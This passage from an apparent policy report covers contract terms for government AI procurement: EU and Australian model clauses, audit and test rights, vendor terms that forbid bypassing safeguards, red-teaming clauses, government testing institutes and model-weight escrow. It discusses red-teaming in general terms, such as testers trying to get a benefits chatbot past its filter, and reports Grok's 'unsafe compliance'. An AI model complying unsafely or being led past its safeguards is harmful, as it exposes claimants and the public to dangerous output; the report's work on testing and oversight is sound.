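The duty to repair defects also applies only when the supplier breaches its obligations "under this article". Read literally, that covers a refusal to cooperate with the audit but not a failure to reach the accuracy level promised in a different article. The drafters probably meant the duty to cover a breach of any clause. A separate article requires the supplier to correct the system immediately if it has reason to think the system doesn't comply, but doesn't let the buyer set a deadline. A buyer can extend the repair duty to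 the whole set of clauses by replacing "this article" with "these clauses".

### Tests, updates and records under the EU clauses

Under the clauses, the supplier must test the system before delivery, using measures and thresholds defined beforehand, and must do so in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks. But the clauses define delivery as the moment the supplier tells the buyer that the system meets all the agreed conditions, so the buyer's chance to check this has to come from the main contract. The European Commission's 2023 draft for lower-risk systems states that the clauses don't cover acceptance, intellectual property or liability, and that buyers should attach them to an agreement that does.

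The buyer also has to set the required accuracy. The annex on accuracy contains only a heading and the instruction "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." The benefits agency could specify that the chatbot may give wrong answers to at most 4 percent of a hidden set of questions, with the same limit for questions in Spanish. If the agency leaves the annex blank or copies in whatever figure the vendor offers, an auditor will have little to measure the chatbot against.

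The documentation terms are stronger. The technical documents must be good enough for the buyer "or a third party" to assess compliance. They must identify the version, include test logs and signed test reports, and describe any pre-trained models from other companies and the licenses that cover them. An agency that buys through an integrator could use these documents to find out whether the developer's license forbids the tests it wants to run. It couldn't use the clauses to audit the developer, though, because they bind only the supplier and don't require it to pass its obligations on to the developer.

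The clauses do not require the supplier to give notice before an update. The buyer gets an extra audit after a Substantial Modification, defined as a change that affects compliance and was not planned in the supplier's original assessment of the system, or one that changes the system's purpose. A supplier that lists regular model updates as planned changes can therefore make them without giving the buyer an extra audit. For unplanned changes, the definition is circular because the buyer may need an audit to learn whether a change affected compliance. It would be simpler to allow an extra audit whenever the supplier replaces the model.

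The supplier must keep the system's automatic logs for the life of the contract and hand them over at the end. This protects an agency that forgets to collect them better than GSA's deletion rule does. But the duty covers only logs under the supplier's control, which may exclude those on a developer's servers. Live access is also optional.

Neither EU text contains an exemption for trade secrets. Both mention source code only in an optional paragraph of the article on explaining individual decisions. That article would have helped Houston's teachers, because it requires the supplier to provide the information that affected people need to verify how the system produced a particular output, and lets the buyer share it with them. The whole article is optional in the high-risk version, probably because EU law separately gives people a right to an explanation of many high-risk decisions. In the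 light version, only the source code paragraph is optional.

### The light version and the EU AI Act

The European Commission (2025) left the audit article out of the light version, but the supplier must still provide everything needed to demonstrate compliance. According to a comparison published by the Oregon State Bar, the terms on documentation and logs are essentially the same in both versions. An outside evaluator could therefore read the supplier's test reports but would have no right to interview the engineers who wrote them. An agency would probably use the light version for a benefits chatbot that explains the rules but doesn't decide claims, though it could still copy the audit article from the high-risk version.

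The high-risk clauses largely follow the requirements of the EU AI Act, which regulates AI according to its risk. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* notes that the Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but that its terms apply in stages. Legislators originally set August 2, 2026 for most of the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and hiring, so a buyer needs to check which date applies to its system. A signed contract binds the supplier from signature, even if the Act's duties don't apply yet.

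The official commentary, as the Oregon State Bar quotes it, describes the clauses as "intended to apply until the AI Act is fully applicable". An agency that wants independent evaluation should keep using them after that. Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must give its technical documentation to regulators and its instructions for use to customers. The Act doesn't give customers a right to an audit, so that right will still have to come from the contract.

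### Australian, American and British clauses

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency released version 2.0 of its AI model clauses on March 17, 2025 (Hogan Lovells, *Australia’s Model Clauses provide framework for AI procurement*). The drafters had looked at the EU clauses, among other models, according to *Legal update no. 327* from AGS, the Australian government's own lawyers. When a seller helps an agency develop an AI tool, the clauses require the seller to report harm to people or property and to build in a "circuit breaker" that can stop the system immediately (Johnson Winter Slattery, 2025). Buyers may also need the government's model terms on cyber risk, which AGS says include a detailed right to audit the seller's performance of the contract.

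The Digital Transformation Agency has also written a complete contract, the *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)*, with separate AI clauses for off-the-shelf systems and for systems that the seller customizes or builds for the buyer. The table compares the template's terms with the two EU texts.

| Term | EU, high-risk | EU, light | Australian cloud template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Yearly, or in relation to a Substantial Modification | None; information on request | Seller must permit audits; auditing its AI records is optional |
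| Auditor and costs | Buyer or independent auditor; buyer pays, but owes the supplier no fee after a breach | None | Separate clause on costs |
| Technical documentation | Enough for the buyer or a third party to assess compliance | Same | Information on the underlying model; other documentation optional |
| Tests before acceptance | By the supplier, in the buyer's environment on request | Same | Acceptance testing and AI testing both optional |
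| Updates | New documents and a new conformity assessment after a Substantial Modification; no advance notice | New documents; no advance notice | General clause on modifications; optional clause on iterations, only for customized or custom-built systems |
| Logs | Kept, then handed over; live access optional | Same | Standard clause on logging |
| Trade secrets | No exemption; source code optional | Same | Clause protecting the seller's confidential information, with exceptions |
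| Subcontractors | No flow-down | No flow-down | Clause extending terms to subcontractors |

Unlike the EU clauses, the Australian template is a whole contract, with prices, service levels and termination terms. But its testing terms are optional, so a hurried buyer could delete the ones an independent evaluation most depends on. A buyer of an off-the-shelf chatbot also gets no clause specifically for new versions, even though the vendor is likely to update the chatbot often.

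Several of its ordinary commercial terms would help an evaluator. As under GSA's clause, a seller can't use click-through terms to forbid testing. The buyer may adjust past payments if it determines that the product did not meet the contract, so it can reduce what it paid for a product that fails a test. An optional clause rules out automatic renewal of cloud subscriptions, so the buyer can demand new test results before it pays for another term.

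American local governments can draw on shared contract terms from the GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José launched in 2023. In March 2024 the coalition released standard contract clauses and an AI FactSheet, a form on which the vendor describes its training and test data, performance and bias (Carnegie Endowment, 2024; one author worked for San José). The coalition lists auditing among the clauses' topics in its slides on them, and says the clauses should give agencies "more teeth on AI-specific issues". The clauses supplement an agency's existing terms on privacy and security.

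San José requires a FactSheet for purchases that its privacy office classes as high-risk. Cybersecurity and privacy staff review the answers, and testing and monitoring follow. The city skips these steps for low-risk purchases, which keeps the workload manageable for an office without its own budget line.

The coalition also runs an online hub where agencies can find and reuse one another's AI contracts. The hub serves local and state governments too, unlike the federal repository that Vought ordered.

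In Britain, the best-known model AI clauses come from a professional body, the Society for Computers and Law, not from the government. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public buyers, lists them beside the EU, Australian and GovAI texts. The society's separate clauses on the EU AI Act are meant as high-level guidance on how the Act affects contracts, so an agency would have to add its own terms on test access, error limits and testing periods.

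### What 215 state contracts contain

*How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, contains the best available count of terms in signed contracts. Kim and Kesari split 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida into 3,771 provisions and sorted them by subject.

| Type of provision | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
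| Standard boilerplate, such as indemnities | 77% | 2,900 |
| Transparency, including audit rights and reporting duties | 5.3% | 200 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.0% | 113 |
| Fairness and accountability, including bias testing | 2.4% | 90 |
| Everything else | 12.3% | 464 |

The last column and last row are calculated from the published percentages. Kim and Kesari describe the work as ongoing research. They don't explain how they chose the 215 contracts from the more than 1,000 they identified in the three states, whether people or software sorted them, or how often two sorters would agree. Their summary also mentions an analysis of "thousands" of contracts, but these percentages come from the 215.

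Even if the sorting was perfect, the share of provisions that deal with transparency doesn't measure how many agencies can test what they bought. The 215 contracts had about 200 transparency provisions, so at least 15 or so contracts had none. But if 40 contracts had five each, the other 175 would have none, and the share would still be 5.3 percent.

The share also depends on how long the contracts are. An audit clause makes up 10 percent of a contract with ten provisions and 2.5 percent of one with 40, although the buyer has the same right in both. The count does not separate strong terms from weak ones, so a right to send in an outside laboratory and a duty to file a quarterly usage report would both count as transparency. The boilerplate may also contain useful rights, such as the general right to "inspect or test" deliveries in the Environmental Protection Agency's standard terms.

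A more useful study would record, for each contract, whether the buyer may query the system, appoint an outside tester, get its logs and learn of updates. It would also compare AI contracts with ordinary software contracts, since a high share of boilerplate may be normal in both. Still, with only about 90 provisions on fairness and accountability across 215 contracts, most of the contracts must have contained none, and this conclusion doesn't depend much on how the sorters classified borderline provisions.

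Kim and Kesari's main example of the harm that missing contract terms can cause is Michigan's MiDAS, a system for detecting fraud in unemployment claims. Between 2013 and 2015 it wrongly accused more than 34,000 people. The state's contract with the developer, worth around $50 million, had no meaningful terms on bias testing or independent performance audits. They report that the $78 million contract for the replacement system also has none.

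They argue that such terms could have exposed the system's 93 percent false-positive rate early on. That is plausible, but the agency presumably had the case files and could have discovered the problem without the vendor's permission. If 93 of every 100 accusations were wrong, a reviewer who checked 20 at random by hand would have expected to find about 19 mistakes. A contract term would have helped mainly by requiring this check on a fixed date, before the state accepted the system or made the next payment. Kim and Kesari propose a similar "no test, no renewal" rule.

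### How one state's terms spread to others

Many states buy AI through cooperative purchasing instead of negotiating contracts from scratch. A lead state runs the competition and negotiates the terms, and other states and local governments then buy under the same agreement. The National Association of State Procurement Officials runs ValuePoint, the largest such program for states. Kim and Kesari found that more than four in five of the state AI contracts in a 2023 collection by the Electronic Privacy Information Center came through ValuePoint. That collection has 621 contracts and covers all 50 states.

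This saves small buyers time and gives them more bargaining power than they would have alone. But if the lead state forgets to ask for test access, dozens of others may not get it either. They may go without it for years, because contracts in the collection lasted seven years on average, and a language model would go through many versions in that time.

Cooperative purchasing also affects how to interpret the analysis of 215 contracts. Utah led many of the ValuePoint agreements. If several contracts in the sample reuse the same master terms, the lack of an audit right in them reflects one negotiation rather than several independent decisions.

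The same mechanism could spread good terms just as quickly. If a lead state obtained a test account, a hidden-question rule and 30 days with both versions, every state that joined would get them too. Vendors might also prefer this, because they would negotiate once and could plan for one set of tests. Until lead states obtain such terms, a joining state can usually add them in the addendum it signs, although the vendor has less reason to agree once the price is fixed.

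### Whether contracts can regulate public AI

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, thinks governments expect too much of these clauses. In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he calls the British policy of regulating public-sector AI through purchasing a "regulatory hallucination".

He argues that the problem starts with vague official principles. A government that has no detailed law on public-sector AI tells its agencies to buy systems that are fair, safe and transparent. Purchasing staff must turn those words into something measurable, but few have the expertise, so they fall back on industry standards or the vendor's own measures of success. The vendor then assesses itself against those measures, and the contract makes the result look like public oversight. Companies in effect set the rules that are supposed to restrain them,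 and he would have an independent public authority set those rules instead.

Financial pressure makes this worse. In a later essay, *Public Procurement, Digitalisation, and the Values Challenges*, Sanchez-Graells (2024) describes growing pressure on public bodies to seek savings through technology. An agency that has already counted on those savings is unlikely to want a test that might eliminate them.

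The EU clauses support much of his case. The supplier decides whether the remaining risks are acceptable, tests the system before delivery and carries out the conformity assessment by checking its own procedures and documents. The accuracy annex is blank, and an agency without experts will be tempted to ask the supplier what to write there. Evolv helped draft the criteria for the test of its own scanner, which shows how much a vendor can gain from such influence.

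The AI Act won't remove the problem of self-assessment, even though the drafters' commentary describes the clauses as a stopgap until the Act applies in full. The Act also lets the providers of most high-risk systems carry out their own conformity assessments. The audit article is a better answer because it lets a buyer send in an independent auditor, reach its own conclusions and publish them, whatever the supplier's assessment found. But it works only for buyers who can afford an auditor and know what to ask. *Beyond the Buzzwords*, from EIPA, a European institute that trains public officials, supports the clauses but acknowledges that purchasing officers still have to turn them into technical specifications.

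The GovAI Coalition has dealt with vendor influence more directly, by barring vendors from its procurement committee. Its more than 3,000 members work in 900 agencies, so a small city can draw on expertise it could not hire. Vendors can still help with drafting, because they know which promises they can keep. The Open Contracting Partnership warns that unrealistic demands on transparency and accuracy can prolong negotiations or make them fail, and that even a strict contract is not a failsafe.

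Sanchez-Graells's objection is most persuasive for contracts that leave the measuring to the vendor. It is weaker where an agency writes its own questions, keeps them hidden and grades the answers itself, as GSA's clause allows. An independent authority would help agencies that can't do this, by designing tests and employing experts to run them. But it would struggle to notice that one agency's chatbot was quoting last year's income limits, so the agency would still need its own test access to catch that.

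## Red-teaming permission and testing by government institutes

With its own test access, an agency can find out whether its chatbot quotes last year's income limits. But if its testers try to get the chatbot to explain how to falsify a claim, they may breach the vendor's terms. Leading AI vendors forbid customers from bypassing their safeguards, and red-teaming consists largely of attempts to do that. The agency can negotiate permission or rely on government institutes that test models under separate agreements with the developers.

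### What vendors' terms forbid

The most relevant public text for a US agency is the services agreement that OpenAI offers federal buyers, which GSA approved on April 30, 2026. Customers may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", circumvent rate limits or reverse engineer the service. Reverse engineering includes any attempt to discover the "underlying components" of OpenAI's systems, which might cover a tester who gets a model to reveal hidden instructions. The agreement has no exception for testing. GSA reviewed the agreement but left these restrictions as they were in the May 2025 version of OpenAI's ordinary business agreement.

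OpenAI also bars customers from transferring API keys, the credentials that let software send queries, to third parties, so an agency can't lend its key to an outside laboratory. The agency can instead give the laboratory's staff their own accounts, because OpenAI counts a customer's consultants and agents as permitted users. Agencies that use the API for the version with federal security clearance must notify OpenAI if they detect "notable spikes" in severe abuse, which a red-team exercise would probably cause.

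OpenAI's agreement doesn't forbid benchmarking, and the customer owns the model's answers, but it bars either side from making public statements about their relationship without written permission. An error rate describes the product rather than the relationship, but a cautious agency lawyer might still want OpenAI's consent before publishing one.

Terms for individual accounts are stricter. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) prohibit automatic extraction of the model's answers, so a tester with an ordinary ChatGPT account may not use a script to ask 5,000 questions and collect the answers. Anthropic's consumer terms ban most automated access without an API key. Anthropic's terms for schools forbid customers to reverse engineer the service or use it to build a competing one.

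*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the public terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. All five prohibited "platform abuse", a category that often included breaching safeguards. Google's rules were spread over several documents, which made it hard to tell which ones applied. The paper concluded that the terms would prohibit independent red-teaming despite its importance. This conclusion is based on the wording of the terms, not on cases of companies punishing researchers, so it doesn't show how strictly the companies enforce them.

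The companies have a good reason for the ban, since a criminal can claim to be a researcher.

### How a tester can lose an account

Under its ordinary business agreement of May 2025, OpenAI could suspend a customer for any violation of the agreement or OpenAI's policies. Under the federal version, it may suspend an agency's service only to comply with the law or to prevent or end a "Security Emergency", and only for as long as reasonably necessary. If a single user causes the problem, OpenAI must first ask the agency to suspend that user's account.

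This protects testers less than it seems to, because a Security Emergency includes any use that "could reasonably result in a security risk, credible risk of harm" or legal liability. A test that gets a model to produce dangerous instructions could fit that description, even if nobody outside the test sees them. OpenAI must make reasonable efforts to warn the agency but can act without notice if necessary.

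An agency can use the Contract Disputes Act to challenge a suspension for breach, and OpenAI must keep performing the contract while the dispute is pending. But a formal dispute could easily outlast a 15-day or 30-day evaluation window. Breaking the restrictions is also financially risky because it removes the agreement's usual protection against claims for indirect losses such as lost profits.

According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic's commercial terms also let the company suspend a customer's access for violating its use restrictions. Anthropic accepts no liability for the customer's resulting losses, including lost data. A red team should therefore copy its results to its own computers every day.

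### Proposals to protect good-faith testers

Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked AI companies to make two commitments to people who test their models in the public interest. The first, a legal safe harbor, would protect testers from legal action if they followed established practices for reporting security flaws. Under the second, a technical safe harbor, their accounts would be protected from termination. Testers need both because a company that promised not to sue could still stop their work by closing their accounts.

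The proposal depends on who decides whether a tester acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues objected that Meta and Anthropic, which already offered some protection, left this decision to their own "sole discretion". A tester whose findings embarrass a company must then trust that company to judge the test fairly. But companies can't be expected to accept every tester's account of their own motives, so it would suit both sides to have an independent party decide.

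Davidson and colleagues later proposed a standard "Research Use" addendum to vendors' terms, modeled on academic licenses for software and data, that would permit genuine research on sensitive topics under ethical oversight. OpenAI's 2026 terms for consumers and for federal buyers do not include this permission, although the narrower suspension right in the federal agreement provides some of the protection of a technical safe harbor.

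Government testers already have some legal protection. OpenAI's federal agreement doesn't personally bind government employees or people acting on the government's behalf, which should include a hired laboratory's staff. However, this exemption doesn't protect testers who use their own accounts or rule out claims under hacking or copyright law.

An agency also has an easier way to get permission than a university researcher. Under OpenAI's federal agreement, the order form prevails over OpenAI's general terms and policies if they conflict. A sentence in the order form that authorizes red-teaming would therefore override the ban on bypassing safeguards. The agency can't add the sentence to a purchase order that it sends to OpenAI, because the agreement voids terms added that way. If the agency buys through a reseller, only the reseller signs the order form, so the agency should also get OpenAI's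 written consent.

GSA's standard clause may not be enough, since the testing right in its final version covers only automated assessments.

### What a red-teaming clause should specify

The table gives possible terms for the benefits chatbot. The numbers are illustrative, and a riskier system would need stricter ones.

| Subject | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Testers | Agency staff and any laboratory that the agency hires and binds to confidentiality |
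| System | The configured chatbot with its search tool and filter, plus a test copy with the filter off |
| Usage rules | Authorized tests don't breach the ban on bypassing safeguards and aren't grounds for suspension |
| Rate limits | At least 20,000 queries a day during agreed test periods, at the normal price |
| Findings | The agency reports serious flaws to the integrator and the developer within two working days, through a secure channel |
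| Time to fix | Seven days for flaws that could seriously harm claimants and 90 days for others, followed by a retest |
| Publication | The agency may publish general results after the repair or after 90 days, whichever comes first, without methods of attack |

Rate limits can determine whether a test is possible. Suppose testers want to try 500 forbidden requests in 40 phrasings each, or 20,000 queries in total. At 60 queries a minute, they would finish in less than six hours. At 500 a day, they would need 40 days, by which time the vendor might have replaced the model.

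The exemption from usage rules has to protect testers from punishment while keeping the vendor's safeguards on for their accounts. Without those safeguards, they would be testing a different system from the one claimants use. A vendor that knows which accounts belong to testers could also give them a more cautious configuration. The agency can check for this by sending some of the same requests from an ordinary account that the clause also protects but the vendor can't identify in advance.

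The clause should require the integrator to get the developer's consent before testing starts, in addition to giving its own. The developer sees the queries arrive under the integrator's account and, if it hasn't consented, could suspend that account and cut claimants off from the chatbot during the test. The testers should also use a separate account if possible.

Vendors can reasonably insist on time to repair a flaw before anyone describes it in public. They also have an interest in delay, so the clause needs a final date for the repair period. An agency can publish, for example, that testers got past a filter in 12 of 500 attempts without explaining how they did it.

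### GSA's testing platform and its partner at NIST

Few agencies have their own red team. For those that don't, GSA runs USAi, the platform that GAO found was used to test models before GSA committed to multi-year contracts. GSA launched it in August 2025 so that federal employees could try several companies' models before their agencies bought any. By June 2026, more than 25 agencies were using it, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year, according to Bordoloi (2026). Agencies pay a platform fee and their own usage costs.

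In March 2026 GSA signed a memorandum of understanding with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates leading AI models. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says CAISI will help develop ways to measure the performance, security and functionality of models on USAi in real federal work, along with guidelines for testing before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterward. GSA adds that CAISI will help it choose and interpret benchmarks, and that other agencies will get checklists for assessing AI tools themselves.

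This could relieve the shortage of experts that GAO found at several agencies. A benefits agency could take a sound test design from CAISI and add its own questions about appeals and deadlines. But the memorandum is between two parts of the government, so it does not bind vendors. If a developer refuses to explain a result or keep a version running for a retest, GSA has to rely on its contract.

### Models for less than a dollar

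On August 5, 2025, GSA added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to its catalog (GSA, 2025). The announcement described a focus on truthful and unbiased models but mentioned no tests of the three products. GSA may have tested them without announcing it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025) pointed out that catalog terms spare agencies months of negotiation, during which they could have asked for testing rights.

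GSA then negotiated very low prices through a program called OneGov. OpenAI and Anthropic each charged $1 per agency per year, and GSA (2025) announced in September that xAI would offer its Grok models for 42 cents. According to GSA's *Buy SI* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI), by November 25, 2026, OpenAI had switched to a 50 percent discount, and Anthropic to a 40 percent discount, on charges for the amount of text processed. Google, Perplexity and xAI still charged less than 50 cents per agency.

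Cheap access helps agencies run pilots before making large purchases, as GSA advises, but a price close to zero weakens the financial remedies for a failed test. OpenAI's federal agreement limits most liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, which would be $1 for a $1 subscription. If GSA's standard clause applied to a 42-cent order, the vendor's maximum liability for decommissioning would be about 10 cents. The agency can still threaten to leave, but it loses that leverage if its staff come to depend on the product.

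### The dispute over Grok

GSA came close to a deal with xAI in the summer of 2025 but backed out after Grok produced antisemitic slurs, according to The Independent's *Trump officials wanted to give Musk’s xAI a huge contract* (2025), which relied on reporting by Wired. GSA put Grok on sale to agencies that September but had still not added it to USAi, the GSA platform where agencies could already test competing models, FedScoop reported.

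There is little public evidence of a test before the sale. According to FedScoop's *Advocacy groups escalate fight over Grok in government after OneGov deal*, an unnamed official said that GSA's AI safety team had tested Grok 4 and found that it met the agency's guidelines. In Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025), a coalition of advocacy groups asked OMB to suspend federal use of Grok and asked GSA to at least publish its assessment. GSA and OMB didn't reply to FedScoop's questions, and xAI sent an automatic response.

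In February 2026, a Wall Street Journal report preserved by the AI Incident Database described a less favorable assessment. A GSA team had warned that Grok's failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Grok remained off USAi largely because of safety concerns, although the platform's website displayed xAI's logo. Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing service, replied that the agency took AI safety seriously.

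Both assessments may be correct. "Unguarded configurations" presumably means Grok without added instructions or filters, while the earlier test may have covered a version with them. The model could also have changed between the tests. An agency deciding whether to buy would need to know which version and configuration each test covered, along with the results, and GSA appears to have published none of this.

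In March 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Defense Secretary Hegseth whether the Pentagon had tested Grok before reportedly allowing it onto classified systems. Warren (2026) also cited press reports that a classified review by the National Security Agency had found security concerns specific to Grok. She asked for the Pentagon's agreement with xAI and a description of any testing. Her letter isn't evidence that the Pentagon did no testing.

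Concerns among GSA staff kept Grok off the testing platform for months, but GSA still listed it for sale in its catalog in late November 2026.

### Voluntary testing by the US and British institutes

CAISI also tests models that the government may never buy. In August 2024, NIST announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after their release. Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on voluntary cooperation. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024 and published reports on both.

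Voluntary access can be deeper than the access a typical purchase contract provides. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had let the British institute test models with some safeguards turned off. It later refused to supply such models to the Pentagon for operational use. It also reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. Developers cooperate partly because the institutes employ specialists whose findings improve the product, and partly because a confidential report from a friendly tester does them much less harm than a public failure.

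Government institutes concentrate their tests on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and they usually test a general model, so their work can't replace an agency's tests of its own chatbot. The developer also controls how much time the institutes get for testing.

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The 30 days is a maximum, so a company could offer three days and still be within the framework. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the Lawfare analysis mentioned earlier argues that the administration has created a licensing system in practice. Anthropic's forced withdrawals also happened in June, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that fears similar treatment may not feel free to refuse a test. In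 early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so a purchasing officer can't easily find out what the tests cover.

### Outside auditors under the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

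The companies have until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord sets no penalty for missing a date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

Each company will choose and pay its own auditor, as Evolv paid for the test of its weapons scanner. The audits can still be useful, as financial audits are. Companies pay for those too, but outsiders set the accounting standards and auditors can be held liable for negligence. The safety auditors will start work before the control standards are due, so the first reports may depend heavily on what each company and its auditor decide to examine.

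### How voluntary tests compare with a contract right

The important differences for a buyer are who can stop the testing, who sees the results and what the agency can do about them. Where an arrangement's full terms aren't public, some entries in the table are inferences from the fact that it is voluntary.

| Arrangement | Who can end it | Who sees the results | Whether the buying agency can act on them |
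|---|---|---|---|
| Testing right in a purchase contract | The vendor can't end it alone during the contract, unless the terms allow it | The agency, and anyone else the contract permits | Yes, using the remedies in the contract |
| GSA's memorandum with CAISI | Probably either agency | GSA, CAISI and agencies they share results with | It can decline to buy; other remedies depend on its contract |
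| Institutes' agreements with developers | Probably either side | The institute and the developer; others see what they release | Only if it gets the results and its contract provides a remedy |
| June 2026 framework | A company can decline in principle, but may fear the consequences | The government; wider access is unclear | Unclear |
| Audits under the accord | The company, without penalty | The company and its auditor | Only if the company shares the report and the contract provides a remedy |

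A contract right is the only one of these that a small agency can enforce by itself. The institutes have more expertise and can sometimes test a model before any customer has it, so an agency would benefit from using their work. It could require each bidder to disclose tests by the institutes and accord auditors, and to report any serious flaw these testers find later.

Under its federal agreement, OpenAI gives an agency its latest independent security audit reports once a year, on written request. The reports are confidential, but the agency may show them to contractors who need them and accept the same restrictions. An agency could ask for the accord's safety audits on the same terms. It could also ask for the right to suspend a product or rerun its own tests if an audit finds a serious problem.

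## Escrow of model weights

A contract right to test a model is of little use once the vendor has shut the model down. Weight escrow could keep testing possible by placing a copy of the weights with a third party, who releases it under agreed conditions. Government buyers already have a similar arrangement for ordinary software.

### How software escrow works

Baldia's *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements* describes a contract among three parties: a developer, a customer and a neutral agent. The agent stores the software's source code (the instructions that programmers write), its documentation and other essential materials. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the standard agreements of NCC, an escrow agent, give the developer 30 days to make the deposit. NCC runs the checks the parties have chosen and keeps the material until the agreement ends or a release event occurs. Typical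 release events are the developer's insolvency and a serious failure to maintain the software.

VITA's *Source code escrow*, part of a manual that Virginia's state technology agency wrote for public buyers, recommends verifying that the deposit works. This means listing the files and confirming that they are readable, checking that the documentation and tools are there, and building, testing and installing the program from the deposited code. Otherwise the buyer may discover only after the developer goes bankrupt that an essential file is missing. The developer also has to update the deposit whenever it changes the software.

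VITA warns that suppliers tend to resist escrow and treat the fee as an extra cost. An agency can make the supplier pay it, but a bankrupt supplier may stop paying the escrow agent just when the agency needs the code. US bankruptcy law does let a customer enforce an escrow agreement that accompanies a software license.

These terms mainly protect customers from losing support. VITA's sample clause releases the code if the supplier is "unable or unwilling to support the software". That wouldn't help an agency whose vendor keeps a chatbot running well but refuses to allow testing. VITA also lists a broader release condition, the supplier's failure to perform any obligation under the agreement. If the agreement includes a duty to allow testing, a refusal could trigger release of the deposit.

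### What a model deposit would have to contain

An agency that received only the weights would have a very large file of numbers and no way to question it. To recreate the benefits chatbot as claimants saw it, the agent would need:

1. **The weights**, including any changes from extra training for this customer, and the files that convert text into the units the model processes.
2. **The inference code**, which loads the weights and produces answers, with the exact versions of the other software it relies on.
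3. **The rest of the production system**: the integrator's instructions, the filter, the search tool and the rulebook as it stood at the time. A filter may itself be a model with its own weights.
4. **Version records** that show which combination of these parts was in service on which dates.
5. **Evaluation data**: the agency's test questions and the answers that the live system gave. The agency should encrypt the questions so the vendor can't read them.
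6. **Hardware** with enough memory to run the model.
7. **People** who know how to install it and recognize when it is working badly.

The first two items belong to the developer and the third mostly to the integrator. An agreement between the agency, the integrator and the escrow agent would therefore not cover the weights unless the developer also signed.

The agent also has to check that the vendor deposited the right model. It could do this with a hash, a short code calculated from a file that in practice changes whenever the file does. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a paper on customizing proprietary models, proposes that the provider publish the hash of its base model before it signs a contract with any customer, when it has no particular customer to target with a doctored model. An agency could ask bidders to do the same, and the agent could compare the published hash with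 the hash of the deposited model.

A matching hash doesn't prove that the live service runs the deposited model. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests that the developer's cloud provider could compare hashes when the developer sets up the service, but this fails if the developer uses its own hardware. The escrow agent could instead send the same prompts to the deposited model and the live service, then compare the responses using the statistical test that Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied to services offering Llama. The deposit would provide the reference copy that the test needs and that buyers of closed models otherwise lack.

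### Continuity, past decisions and inspection

An agency might want a deposit for any of three purposes, which call for different release conditions.

| Purpose | When to release the deposit | Who would use it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the service running | Insolvency, or an end to support without a replacement | The agency or a new contractor, for months | The whole system, with hardware for every user |
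| Rerun a test on the version that made a past decision | An appeal, lawsuit or investigation | A tester, for days | The whole system as it stood on that date, with hardware for a few users |
| Inspect the model's internals (white-box access) | A fixed date, or suspicion of a hidden fault | A specialist laboratory, for weeks | The weights, the inference code and tools for examining them |

Ordinary escrow releases model weights only if the developer becomes insolvent or breaches the contract. A developer that retires a model on schedule is not insolvent and not necessarily in breach, so a claimant's appeal a year later would not trigger the release of the weights.

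Suppose an AI system recommended refusing someone's benefits, and the claimant suspects that her address counted against her. The log shows what the system recommended, but not what it would have recommended for the same person at another address. A tester has to change the address and rerun the version of the system that made the recommendation. Because the answers can vary from run to run, the tester should run the case perhaps 100 times with each address. The claimant has strong evidence if the system recommends refusal 80 times with her real address and 20 times with another, but not if the counts are 52 and 49. Houston's teachers similarly needed a way to recalculate their scores with corrected data.

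For this purpose the escrow agent needs every version that made decisions, since the latest one may behave differently. A seven-year contract with two model changes a year would produce about 15 deposits. The usual 30-day deposit deadline may be too long, because the vendor could replace a faulty version before then.

### No known government examples

No public government contract is known to require a deposit of model weights, and no known official guidance directs agencies to demand one. Unpublished contracts, which include most federal AI contracts, may still contain such a term.

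US policy leans against escrow, although an agency could argue that a deposit it can't open isn't the kind of disclosure that OMB discourages. In March 2026, GSA's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions* offered agencies an "irrevocable" license, but only for the length of the contract and through "agreed-upon methods" of access. An agency with such a license would still have no model to run if the vendor of a hosted chatbot closed down.

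### The F-35 simulator

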